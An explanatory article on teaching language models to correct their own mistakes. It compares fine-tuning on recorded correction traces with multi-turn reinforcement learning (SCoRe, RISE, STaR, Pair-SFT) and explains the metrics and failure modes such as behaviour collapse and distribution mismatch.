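# Teaching Models to Correct Their Own Mistakes: Recorded Correction Traces or Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning

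## What it means to teach a model to correct itself

A large language model is a program that writes text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of the text so far. Such models make errors in arithmetic, code and longer chains of reasoning, and since at least 2022 researchers have tried to get them to correct these errors themselves. In self-correction, a model revises its own earlier output to fix wrong results while keeping correct results correct. Both parts of this definition matter, because a model that rewrites everything on request will spoil good answers.

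### A wrong answer and its revision

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Gemini model trained with the paper's method, SCoRe. The model was asked what remainder (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) leaves on division by 7 if n leaves remainder 2. It replaced the three factors by 4, 6 and 8, multiplied them to get 192, and answered 1. The correct answer is 3, since 192 = 27 × 7 + 3. The model then received a standard instruction, which suggested that the solution might contain an error due to a misunderstanding of the question and ended, "Please correct the error, if any, and rewrite the solution." This left open whether the answer was wrong, and the suggested cause was misleading, because the model had set the problem up correctly and made its mistake in the last division. On the second attempt, it reduced 8 to 1 before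 multiplying, got 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, and answered 3.

Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives a probability to each output in each context. Let x be the problem, y₁ the first attempt, p the instruction and y₂ the revision. The policy π draws y₁ from π(· | x) and y₂ from π(· | x, y₁, p). The same weights (the model's adjustable numbers) produce both attempts, and only the context differs. A rollout is one complete run of the model on a task, which in this example includes the attempt of 1 and the revision to 3. A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an output is correct. For this problem, it can be a few lines of code that compare the final number with 3. Kumar and colleagues use such a verifier during training but not at test time.

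Training can use such a run in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights to make a target text, such as the corrected solution, more probable in its context. The model learns to imitate text that somebody has chosen in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, the verifier gives each one a reward (in the simplest case, 1 for right and 0 for wrong), and the update makes the outputs with higher rewards more probable, so no target text is needed. Multi-turn reinforcement learning applies this to rollouts of several attempts or steps.

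The source of the training data also matters. On-policy data come from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as another model, a person, a program, or an earlier version of the same model. Suppose a team saves ten thousand exchanges like the one above, each with a wrong attempt and a correct revision, and uses them to fine-tune the model that wrote them. These saved exchanges, called correction traces, are on-policy only for the first update. After that, the weights have changed, so the model may no longer make the mistake with 192 and may make others that the traces don't include.

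### With and without outside feedback

In the example, the model had only its own first attempt to work from. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this setting intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model revises with no outside signal that the first attempt was wrong. Correction is usually easier for a model that writes code, because it can get outside feedback. If its program crashes, the compiler or interpreter returns an error message, often with a line number. If the task comes with unit tests, running them shows whether the program does what they require. Search results, calculators, proof assistants and human comments can also provide feedback.

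Experiments can easily cross from one setting to the other unnoticed. Some early ones used the answer key only to decide when the model should stop revising. A loop that stops as soon as the answer is right can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the model is spared the hardest part of the task, which is judging whether its answer is already right. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a subtler case in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey of the field. If a model may use a search engine only while revising, any improvement may show only that search helps, since the model could have searched before its first answer. They regard code execution as a fairer test because a model can't easily run a program before writing it. Some tasks also have answers that are easy to check without a tool. Anyone who combines four given numbers to make 24 can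 see at once whether the result is 24, and Kamoi and colleagues treat such tasks as nearly equivalent to having a tool.

Intrinsic correction is harder than correction with external feedback because the model must find the error as well as fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides correction into detecting an error, locating it, and producing a correct version. A failed unit test detects the error, and an error message often helps locate it.

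*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested separately whether models can find a mistake and whether they can repair it once told where it is. The team collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators, who needed no special expertise, agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks they labelled. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it named the right step, or correctly reported no mistake, in only 52.87% of cases. The team then told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it regenerate the solution from that step. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the team picked the step at random.

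The test is limited because the puzzles are artificial and GPT-4 was looking for PaLM 2's mistakes instead of its own. On the shuffled-objects task, revision using the true location of the mistake corrected 43.92% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.67% of right ones. Leaving right answers alone matters more as a model's initial accuracy rises. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at those rates, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8% because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil.

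### What prompting achieved in 2023

The simplest way to get a model to revise its answer is to ask it to, without any further training. Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. When they used the answer key to decide when to stop, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without the key, it fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much further on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options there often look relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards choosing one of them. More generally, they think the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

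The drop in accuracy varied widely. GPT-3.5 lost barely a point on GSM8K. With the mildest of three review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on a sample of 200 questions, a difference of one question. So the claim that rechecking made answers worse is fair for 2023, but the collapse on CommonSenseQA was not typical.

Earlier papers had reported that models could correct themselves when prompted. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed those papers and found that the successes mostly came from help that a real user would not have, such as the answer key, or from a poor first prompt. Huang and colleagues showed the problem with poor first prompts on a task in which the model must write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original experiment did not clearly ask for all the concepts until it gave feedback on the first attempt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into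 the first prompt, the first attempts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major work had shown prompted self-correction succeeding under fair conditions on general tasks.

That verdict describes the models of its time. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found that asking for a revision now often helps, especially where checking is easy. On Boolean satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula hold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score rose from 60.68% to 82.91%. Gains on harder reasoning sets were smaller and uneven, and two of the five models did slightly worse on the multiple-choice part of one set. Huang and colleagues had urged researchers to compare revision with spending the same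 computation on several independent answers and a vote. Stav and colleagues did not make that comparison, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation alone.

### Why anyone expected training to help

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer in the first place. The usual reply is that a model often has what it needs but fails to use it on the first try. Kumar and colleagues observe that a strong model can often complete part of a proof when given the rest, yet cannot write the whole proof from scratch. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *Recursive Introspection*, the paper that introduced the training method RISE. They report that before any of their training, Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved 33.7% of GSM8K problems with a single answer and 49.4% with a majority vote over five independent answers. So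 for many of the problems it missed with a single answer, the model already produced the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

When a model revises an answer, it also has its earlier attempt in context and can use that text as intermediate work. But rereading the answer will not supply a fact the model never learned, and Qu and colleagues expect that training it to revise answers that depend on such facts would only encourage it to make things up.

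A more direct test of unused ability came later. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. For a statement as simple as "1 + 1 is 3", a model may correct the user at once and let the identical line stand in its own reply. Tsui defines a blind spot as

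1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

It averaged 64.5% over 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced it by 89.3% without any training, so these models could fix many of the errors they had let stand.

Planted errors are a special case. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to notice the errors, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't show what share of a model's real mistakes training could recover. Models have unused ability that training could draw on, but it is much less certain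 how much of it applies to the errors they actually make.

### Two questions that are easy to merge

Planted errors differ from natural ones, and natural errors also differ from model to model, so it may matter whose mistakes a model learns to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the stronger DeepSeek, and proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but if something like this pattern holds, one model's recorded errors and fixes could be poor practice material for another model, or for the same model after further training.

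Whether the model should learn by imitation or by reward is a separate question from where the mistakes come from. Popular summaries tend to treat the two as a single choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but either training signal can be paired with either source of mistakes, which gives four combinations.

| | Learning by imitation | Learning by reward |
|---|---|---|
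| Recorded mistakes | Fine-tune on stored traces, each with an error and its fix | Show the model a stored wrong attempt, let it write the revision, and reward the revision if the verifier accepts it |
| The model's own current mistakes | Let the current model make an attempt, attach a better answer, and fine-tune on the result | Let the current model make both the attempt and the revision, and reward how they turn out |

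All four combinations exist in practice. Fine-tuning on stored traces is the easiest to set up, since one file can serve many training runs. RISE collects fresh attempts from the current model, pairs them with better answers, and trains on those with weighted supervised learning. Qu and colleagues describe their aim as independent of whether the model is trained with reinforcement learning. SCoRe rewards the model for its own attempts and revisions. In some runs, Kumar and colleagues also started from stored first attempts by the untrained model, a setup that belongs in the upper right cell.

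The rows sort methods by who made the mistake and when. Who writes the fix is a separate choice. In RISE, a stronger model can write it, or the learner can be sampled several times and its best answer kept. Traces that the learner's starting version wrote before training began belong in the upper row, even though they are, loosely speaking, the model's own.

A fair comparison needs to vary the source of the mistakes and the training signal separately. An experiment that compares fine-tuning on stored traces with multi-turn reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts changes both at once, moving from the upper left cell of the table to the lower right. A difference in the outcome could therefore come from either change or from both.

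## How to measure whether a model corrects its own mistakes

A model can give more right answers after training because it corrects its mistakes better, or because it makes fewer mistakes on its first attempt. Final accuracy cannot separate these two effects, so experiments on self-correction score the first attempt as well as the revision.

### Five numbers from two attempts

Kumar and colleagues use five measures for a model that makes two attempts at each problem:

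- Accuracy@t1 is the share of problems that the model gets right on the first attempt.
- Accuracy@t2 is the share that it gets right on the second attempt.
- Δ(t1, t2) is Accuracy@t2 minus Accuracy@t1, the net gain or loss from revising.
- Fixes, written Δi→c, are the problems that go from incorrect to correct, as a share of all problems.
- Breakages, written Δc→i, are the problems that go from correct to incorrect, as a share of all problems.

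The right answers at the second attempt are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that the model fixed. Therefore

Accuracy@t2 = Accuracy@t1 + fixes − breakages.

The team's test set for mathematics was 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Before any training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right on the first attempt, fixed 4.6% and broke 15.8%, which gives 52.6 + 4.6 − 15.8 = 41.4% on the second. In numbers of problems:

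| | Second attempt right | Second attempt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 184 | 79 | 263 |
| First attempt wrong | 23 | 214 | 237 |
| Total | 207 | 293 | 500 |

Asking for a revision cost the model 56 right answers, or 11.2 points.

A near-zero change in accuracy between first and second answers can come from very different behaviour. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had eleven models answer the same questions twice. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, DeepSeek-7B-Chat went from 57.8% to 57.6% and Llama3-70B-Instruct from 76.3% to 76.4%. DeepSeek hardly changed its answers, keeping 98.8% of the right ones and fixing 1.2% of the wrong ones. Llama fixed 49.3% of its wrong answers and changed 15.3% of its right ones to wrong ones. These changes almost cancelled out because Llama began with about three times as many right answers as wrong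 ones.

### Rates among right and wrong answers

Reporting fixes and breakages as shares of all problems is misleading when two models have different first-attempt accuracies. A model that gets 95% of its first attempts right can fix at most 5% of all problems, while one that starts at 50% can fix up to 50%. A fairer comparison divides fixes by the number of wrong first attempts and breakages by the number of right ones. For untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash, the fix rate is 4.6 / 47.4 = 9.7% and the breakage rate is 15.8 / 52.6 = 30%.

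Kumar and colleagues report a fix rate of 9.5%, a small discrepancy. In the same sentence, they describe 15.8% as the share of correct answers that the model changed, but it is a share of all problems. Readers who take this literally will think the model made correct answers wrong about half as often as it did.

Yang and colleagues call the share of right answers that stay right the Confidence Level (CL), and the share of wrong answers that the model fixes the Critique Score (CS). The accounting identity then becomes a weighted average:

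Accuracy@t2 = Accuracy@t1 × CL + (1 − Accuracy@t1) × CS.

For Gemini this is 0.526 × 0.70 + 0.474 × 0.097 = 0.414, as before. Revision therefore helps only if the fix rate divided by the breakage rate exceeds the ratio of right to wrong first attempts, so the same rates can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 23.9% of its wrong answers and broke 3.2% of its right ones, a ratio of about 7.5. It needed a ratio of nearly 15 to break even, so its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

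These conditional rates don't completely remove the influence of starting accuracy. If stronger models do make deeper errors, the same fix rate is harder for them to reach. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a model kept a wrong answer it could have corrected or faced a problem beyond its ability.

Neither rate means much without the other, since a model can fix more wrong answers by changing more answers overall. When Yang and colleagues replaced their neutral request with one that urged Llama3-8B-Instruct to look for errors, its fix rate on GSM8K rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 91.7% to 77.7%. By the formula, this would lower its second-attempt accuracy from 78% to about 69%. A prompt that encouraged confidence had the opposite effect on both rates. If a higher fix rate is the only result reported for a training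 method, the training may have done no more than the critical prompt did.

### How much of a difference is noise

A test set is a sample of possible problems, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. To estimate the error in Δ, score each problem +1 if the model fixed it, −1 if the model broke it and 0 otherwise. Δ is the average of these scores, and its standard error is roughly

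√(problems fixed + problems broken) / number of problems.

For untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash, that is √(23 + 79) / 500 = 10.1 / 500, or 2.0 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of −11.2 give a range from about −15.2 to −7.2, so the loss is much too large to be an accident of the 500 problems. (The exact formula subtracts (fixed − broken)² / n from the sum under the root, where n is the number of problems. Here it gives 1.96 points instead of 2.02.)

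Both accuracies come from the same set of problems, but a common mistake is to calculate the error as if they came from separate sets. That would give an error of 3.1 points here, which is too large because most problems have the same result on both attempts and contribute nothing to the difference.

Small gains need more caution. If a model fixes 30 problems out of 500 and breaks 20, it gains 2 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the true effect could easily be zero. Code tests are often smaller. HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, has only 164 problems, and the untrained Gemini 1.0 Pro gained 3.0 points on it from revising. The percentages correspond to 13 problems fixed and 8 broken, so the standard error is 2.8 points. This is too little evidence to conclude that the model could already correct its code.

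The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of test problems. Training the same model again with a different random seed could produce a different Δ, and one run's test results can't show how much Δ would vary between runs.

### Three checks on what the model learned

The five measures show whether revision worked but little about why a failed revision went wrong, so Kumar and colleagues add three diagnostic tests.

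One test compares how well a model corrects old mistakes with how well it corrects current ones. Researchers save a set of first attempts from the starting model. At intervals during training, they ask the current model to revise both these saved attempts and fresh attempts of its own. If correction improves on the saved attempts but gets worse on the fresh ones, the model has learned to fix mistakes that it no longer makes. Kumar and colleagues found this problem, called distribution mismatch, in a model they had fine-tuned on recorded corrections.

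As a model improves, its easy mistakes disappear first, so its remaining errors may be harder to fix even if its skill at revising has not declined. For code, Kumar and colleagues tested correction of old mistakes on MBPP-R, a set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, and correction of the model's own mistakes on HumanEval. These are different programming tasks, so the comparison is less controlled than the one in mathematics. Since every program in MBPP-R is faulty, it also cannot be used to test whether a model would spoil a working program.

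Another test measures the edit distance between the two attempts, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Kumar and colleagues divide this distance by the combined length of both texts, so a ratio of 0 means the model copied its first attempt. They plot the distribution of ratios because an average could hide a large group of exact copies. A cluster of ratios at zero is a sign of behaviour collapse, in which a model learns to give its best answer first and then change little or nothing. They also compare the ratios on training problems with those on new problems to see whether the model edits its answers similarly on both.

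Edit distance measures changes in wording, but a small edit may be enough to fix an arithmetic error, and Qu and colleagues observed that a RISE-trained model often rephrased a correct solution without changing its answer. The third test therefore counts how often the final answer changes. Kumar and colleagues track this rate during training, where a steady fall towards zero is a sign that the model has stopped trying alternatives.

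Changes from one wrong answer to another also matter, although they don't change any of the five measures. Huang and colleagues count them separately when they break down GPT-3.5's revisions. After two rounds on GSM8K, the model had kept its initial answer 74.7% of the time. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

A low rate of change is not always a fault. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate among copies of a model with self-correction by each copy alone. It reports that a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons at length before answering changed its answers in 2.2% to 6.1% of cases, compared with 42% to 90% for similarly sized models without such reasoning. The reasoning model may do much of its checking before it gives the first answer. To distinguish this from collapse, an evaluator has to check how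 many wrong answers remain and whether the model fixes any of them.

### Controls for a fair test

Revising an answer takes extra computation, so the fair baseline is a vote over independent answers that uses the same amount of computation, as Huang and colleagues recommended. They tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer and 83.0% after a debate that used nine responses, but a vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

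Voting is not a useful control with only two answers, because a disagreement is a tie, and picking one at random does no better on average than a single answer. Kumar and colleagues therefore test with more solutions per problem. They compare 2K independent solutions with K independent solutions plus one revision of each, and take a vote in both cases. At 32 solutions per problem, SCoRe's combination of sampling and revision gained 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 for sampling alone.

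The same control can reverse a conclusion about training. After Qu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with RISE on its own data, voting over five successive attempts raised its GSM8K score from 65.6% to 73.8%, but voting over five parallel attempts reached 80.7%. The model improved over its turns, but a user with enough compute for five answers would have done better to sample them in parallel than to ask for revisions.

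Counting responses only roughly equalises computation, since a revision must also process the earlier attempt and may be longer. *The Cost of Consensus* counts tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. When the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B was tested on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems, a single answer used 1,811 tokens per problem, the self-correction procedure used 12,461 and debate used 22,346.

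A fair test of intrinsic self-correction must also withhold the answer key during revision. Stopping the model at its first right answer would remove all breakages from the untrained Gemini results above and raise accuracy from 41.4% to 52.6 + 4.6 = 57.2%, without making the model any better at revising. If an experiment allows stopping this way, the matching baseline is the share of problems for which at least one of several parallel samples is right. Qu and colleagues make that comparison for their runs with an answer checker.

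The request for a revision must not reveal whether the first attempt was wrong, so researchers should send the same message after every attempt. If they send it only after wrong answers, the request itself signals an error, however neutral its wording. Even when the message is always sent, its wording can push the model towards keeping or changing its answer, as the experiment with Llama3-8B-Instruct showed, so a comparison before and after training should use the same message both times.

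### Why the RISE and SCoRe gains are not comparable

RISE and SCoRe have the same broad aim, but their standard tests without an answer checker differ at almost every step:

| | RISE | SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Message before a revision | "The answer is incorrect. Please try again." | "There might be an error", with a request to correct it "if any" |
| Attempts per problem | Five | Two |
| Answer that counts | Majority vote over all five attempts | Second attempt alone |
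| Sampling | Random (temperature 1.0 for open models) | Most probable choice at each step (temperature 0) |
| Main models trained | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B | Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Flash |
| Test problems | GSM8K and 1,000 from MATH | 500 from MATH, and HumanEval |

RISE's message that the answer is wrong follows right and wrong answers alike, so the model can't use it to tell them apart. The test still differs from SCoRe's, because the model doesn't have to decide whether to look for an error when its first attempt is wrong, but has to resist a false message when its first attempt is right. Qu and colleagues stopped collecting training attempts after the first right answer, so the message was always true in their standard training data, but it was often false in the test without an answer checker.

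In one of the paper's example problems, a gardener plants 2 flowers a day for 15 days and loses 5 of them. A RISE-trained model correctly answered 25 and was then told four times in a row that it was wrong. Its five answers were 25, 25, 35, 25 and 25. The majority vote gives 25, so the temporary mistake does not affect the score. A late correction can also go uncounted, because a model that gives the same wrong answer three times and then the right answer twice is still scored as wrong. The gain from five turns therefore combines better revisions with the ordinary benefit of voting over several answers.

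The number of attempts affects the measured gain even without a vote. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the weighted-average formula to each round in turn, assuming that the two rates stay constant, which its experiments support. Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-8B-Instruct kept 91.7% of its right answers on GSM8K and fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones. At those rates, its accuracy rises from 71.0% on the first attempt to 78.1% on the second and would reach about 84% on the fifth. The same behaviour would therefore produce a gain of 7 points in a two-attempt test and nearly 13 in a five-attempt test.

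Figures with the same name can have different denominators. Qu and colleagues report that Llama2-7B, after one round of RISE on GSM8K, changed 12.3% of its right answers to wrong ones at the first revision. Kumar and colleagues report such changes as a share of all problems, and by that measure the figure is about 4.4%.

The papers also use "gain" for different quantities. RISE's headline gain for Llama2-7B on GSM8K, 17.7 points, is the accuracy of the vote over five attempts minus that of the first attempt. SCoRe's 15.6 points on MATH is the change in Δ caused by training, from −11.2 to +4.4. Comparing 17.7 with either 15.6 or 4.4 therefore doesn't show which method teaches self-correction better. That would require training the same model with each method and scoring both versions on the same problems, with the same message and the same number of attempts.

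## Fine-tuning on recorded correction traces, and its two failures

Before building SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of imitation learning methods. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on recorded correction traces in four ways and scored every version on the same 500 MATH problems. They adapted two existing methods, STaR and a pairing method they called Pair-SFT, but neither taught the model to fix noticeably more of its own mistakes.

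### Where STaR and Pair-SFT came from

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) originally designed STaR to improve single answers, with no revision. They had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They then fine-tuned the original model on the solutions that reached the right answer, and used the resulting model to write the next batch. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had written it without the hint. On CommonsenseQA, the final model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

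Zelikman and colleagues point out that this filtering is a rough form of reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the gradient of the expected reward is the average of

(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × ∇ log p(reasoning, answer | question).

Wrong solutions contribute nothing to the gradient, which leaves only the gradient for imitating the right ones. STaR only approximates this gradient because it takes many training steps on each batch and samples only the model's most probable solution. Training by imitation and training by reward are therefore more alike here than they sound.

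Pair-SFT descends from a method designed for correction. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, used one model, the generator, to write a draft and a separate model, the corrector, to revise it. They sampled several outputs for each problem, scored them, and paired each output with a higher-scoring one for the same problem. The chance of picking a pair for training was proportional to

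exp(α × improvement in score + β × similarity of the two texts),

so the corrector learned mostly from near misses that needed a small fix. Its own revisions then joined the pool for the next round. In one example, the generator's program gave the time spent grooming two dogs in minutes when the question asked for hours, and the corrector added a line dividing by 60.

With GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, as both generator and corrector, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 8.57% to 21.26%. It reached 24.22% when the team used the answer key to send only wrong programs to the corrector. The 2.96-point difference must come from right programs that the corrector broke. It broke about 35% of the right programs and fixed about 17% of the wrong ones. The breakage lowered accuracy only a little because so few programs were right to begin with. At the same rates, Gemini 1.5 Flash would fall from 52.6%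 to about 43%. The training pairs probably contributed to the breakage, since every pair went from a worse output to a better one and none included a draft that should be left alone.

### How the SCoRe team built its traces

Kumar and colleagues prompted the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve MATH problems and then revise its solutions, and recorded a large number of these two-attempt traces. For STaR, they

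1. kept only the traces in which the first attempt was wrong and the revision was right,
2. fine-tuned the model on those traces, and
3. repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

For Pair-SFT, they

1. took a wrong answer and a right answer to the same problem from the recorded data,
2. joined them into an artificial trace, with the right answer in the place of the revision, and
3. fine-tuned the model on these traces for one round.

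Pair-SFT can get more examples than STaR from the same data. Five wrong and five right answers to one problem can make 25 pairs, even if the model never corrected itself on that problem. STaR needs actual corrections, which the untrained model seldom produced. Unlike Welleck and colleagues, the SCoRe team trained a single model to write both attempts and did not add new revisions to the pool.

Every trace in these two datasets starts with a wrong answer, so a model can fit the data perfectly without learning to judge whether an answer needs changing. Kumar and colleagues therefore made a second version of each dataset that also included traces in which both answers were right. They expected these traces to stop the model from changing right answers to wrong ones.

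### What the four versions learned

The results below are numbers of problems out of 500, converted from the published percentages. The standard errors come from the formula for fixes and breakages given earlier.

| Version | First attempt right | Fixed | Broken | Second attempt right | Change in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 263 | 23 | 79 | 207 | −11.2 | 2.0 |
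| STaR | 277 | 27 | 98 | 206 | −14.2 | 2.2 |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 268 | 13 | 11 | 270 | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| Pair-SFT | 262 | 27 | 18 | 271 | +1.8 | 1.3 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 275 | 0 | 0 | 275 | 0 | – |

Pair-SFT without the extra pairs did best, but its gain of 1.8 points is too small to distinguish from zero. The interval of two standard errors on either side runs from about −0.9 to +4.5 points. The 45 changes were 27 fixes and 18 breakages, and if the two were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

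Pair-SFT's change in accuracy from first to second attempt was 13 points better than the untrained model's, a difference well beyond chance. But 12.2 of those points came from breaking fewer right answers and only 0.8 from fixing more wrong ones. A model that copied its first attempt would have gained 11.2 points by this measure. Prompting alone achieved nearly as much. With Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises its answer before rewriting it, the untrained model fixed 16 problems and broke 21, a change of −1.0 points.

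Plain STaR did not reduce breakages. Its result was 3 points worse than the untrained model's, but that is only about one standard error of the difference. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it had not clearly learned when to change an answer. Adding right-to-right pairs cut STaR's breakages from 98 to 11 but also halved its fixes. With the same addition, Pair-SFT changed none of the 500 answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

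It is less clear why plain Pair-SFT turned so few right answers into wrong ones, since its traces also contained only wrong first attempts. One untested explanation is that Pair-SFT taught the model to solve the problem again, which would usually preserve a right answer, because the second half of a trace could come from an unrelated attempt. A STaR revision, by contrast, was written as a reply to the first attempt and usually changed it.

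These results apply to particular training runs. The team tried to give every method the same number of samples and updates, and did not vary settings such as the learning rate between methods. This makes the comparison fairer, but the traces might have produced better results if each method had been tuned separately.

### Behaviour collapse: why imitation can teach copying

Fine-tuning makes each token of the recorded revision more probable, given the problem, the first attempt and the revision so far. The loss for one trace is

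−Σ log π(next token of y₂ | x, y₁, p, earlier tokens of y₂).

Every token counts equally in this sum. Two solutions to the same problem by the same model often share their set-up and most of their steps. Where they do, the model can predict the next token very well from the first attempt, so it can reduce most of its loss by learning to copy that attempt.

Suppose a revision has 100 tokens and differs from the first attempt in only one, and the model cannot tell where the error is. If it gives copying a probability of 0.9 and the correct change 0.1 at every position, its loss is 99 × 0.105 + 2.30 = 12.7. If it raises copying to 0.99 and lowers the change to 0.01, its loss falls to 99 × 0.010 + 4.61 = 5.6. Training therefore favours the second set of probabilities, even though it makes the correction ten times less likely.

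In the MATH tests, the model always chose the most probable token, so with either set of probabilities it would reproduce the whole first attempt, including the mistake. A model could lower its loss further by learning to recognise errors, but it could also do so by memorising where the errors are in its training traces, which would not help with new problems. Right-to-right pairs can further encourage copying because they contain no errors to fix.

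This simplified example matches the edit distances the SCoRe team measured. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its first attempt, while the fine-tuned models often made no edits. Pair-SFT made some changes but still edited much less than the untrained model. Kumar and colleagues call this a form of behaviour collapse. It continued past the first revision, since Pair-SFT's answers did not improve after the second attempt even when it was asked to make up to ten.

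The published histograms for STaR cover only the version with right-to-right pairs. Plain STaR changed 125 of the 500 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, compared with 102 for the untrained model, so it was still revising. The problem was that it did not reliably distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

The content of right-to-right pairs can also matter. Qu and colleagues added them to one round of RISE training with Llama2-7B. When they repeated the right answer at the end of each successful trace, the model's GSM8K score, based on a vote over five attempts, fell from 50.7% to 46.2%. When they added a different right answer instead, the score was 51.1%. They suspect that the duplicated text taught the model a misleading pattern. This fits the copying explanation, although RISE differs from Pair-SFT in other ways.

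Imitation is not the only cause of collapse, because Kumar and colleagues saw it under ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning as well.

### Distribution mismatch: why old mistakes become poor practice

Saved mistakes go out of date because training a model to revise also changes its first attempts. If π₀ is the starting model and π is the current one, the difference is as follows:

- In training, the first attempt comes from π₀ and π learns to produce the recorded revision.
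- In use, both the first attempt and the revision come from π.

This was less of a problem for Welleck and colleagues because their generator did not change, so the drafts their corrector saw after training came from the same generator as the original drafts in the training pool. The SCoRe team used one model for both drafting and correcting, which avoided running two models but allowed the first attempts to drift.

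To look for this drift, Kumar and colleagues tested Pair-SFT on saved and fresh first attempts throughout training. The model became better at fixing the saved attempts, both on training problems and, slightly, on held-out validation problems, while it became worse at fixing its own fresh attempts. The improvement on validation problems suggests that the model had learned something about correction beyond memorising the training answers, but this did not carry over to its new mistakes.

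This decline probably has little to do with the remaining mistakes being harder, because Pair-SFT made about as many mistakes as before, getting 52.4% of first attempts right on the test set, compared with 52.6% before training. Its mistakes had probably changed in kind or moved to different problems, but the curves do not show which.

The decline is small. The plot shows the validation results on a scale from 2% to 10% of problems, so the shifts amount to a few percentage points. On the 500 test problems, the trained model fixed 27 of its own wrong answers, four more than the untrained model. Fine-tuning on recorded mistakes did little to improve the model's ability to fix its own, but did not make it measurably worse.

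Training on old mistakes is a problem for reinforcement learning too. When Kumar and colleagues trained SCoRe without fresh first attempts, its gain from revising fell from 4.4 points to 0.2, according to the version of their paper published in 2025. That model learned from rewards, so imitation cannot explain the small gain.

### Repairing another model's programs

The clearest evidence that correction may fail to transfer comes from code. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, and compared how well it repaired PaLM 2's faulty programs in MBPP-R with how well it revised its own programs on HumanEval. The HumanEval percentages correspond to these numbers of programs:

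| Version | PaLM 2's programs repaired | Its own wrong programs fixed | Its own right programs broken | Change on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.3% | 13 of 76 | 8 of 88 | +3.0 points |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 7 of 72 | 10 of 92 | −1.8 points |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 25 of 78 | 5 of 86 | +12.2 points |

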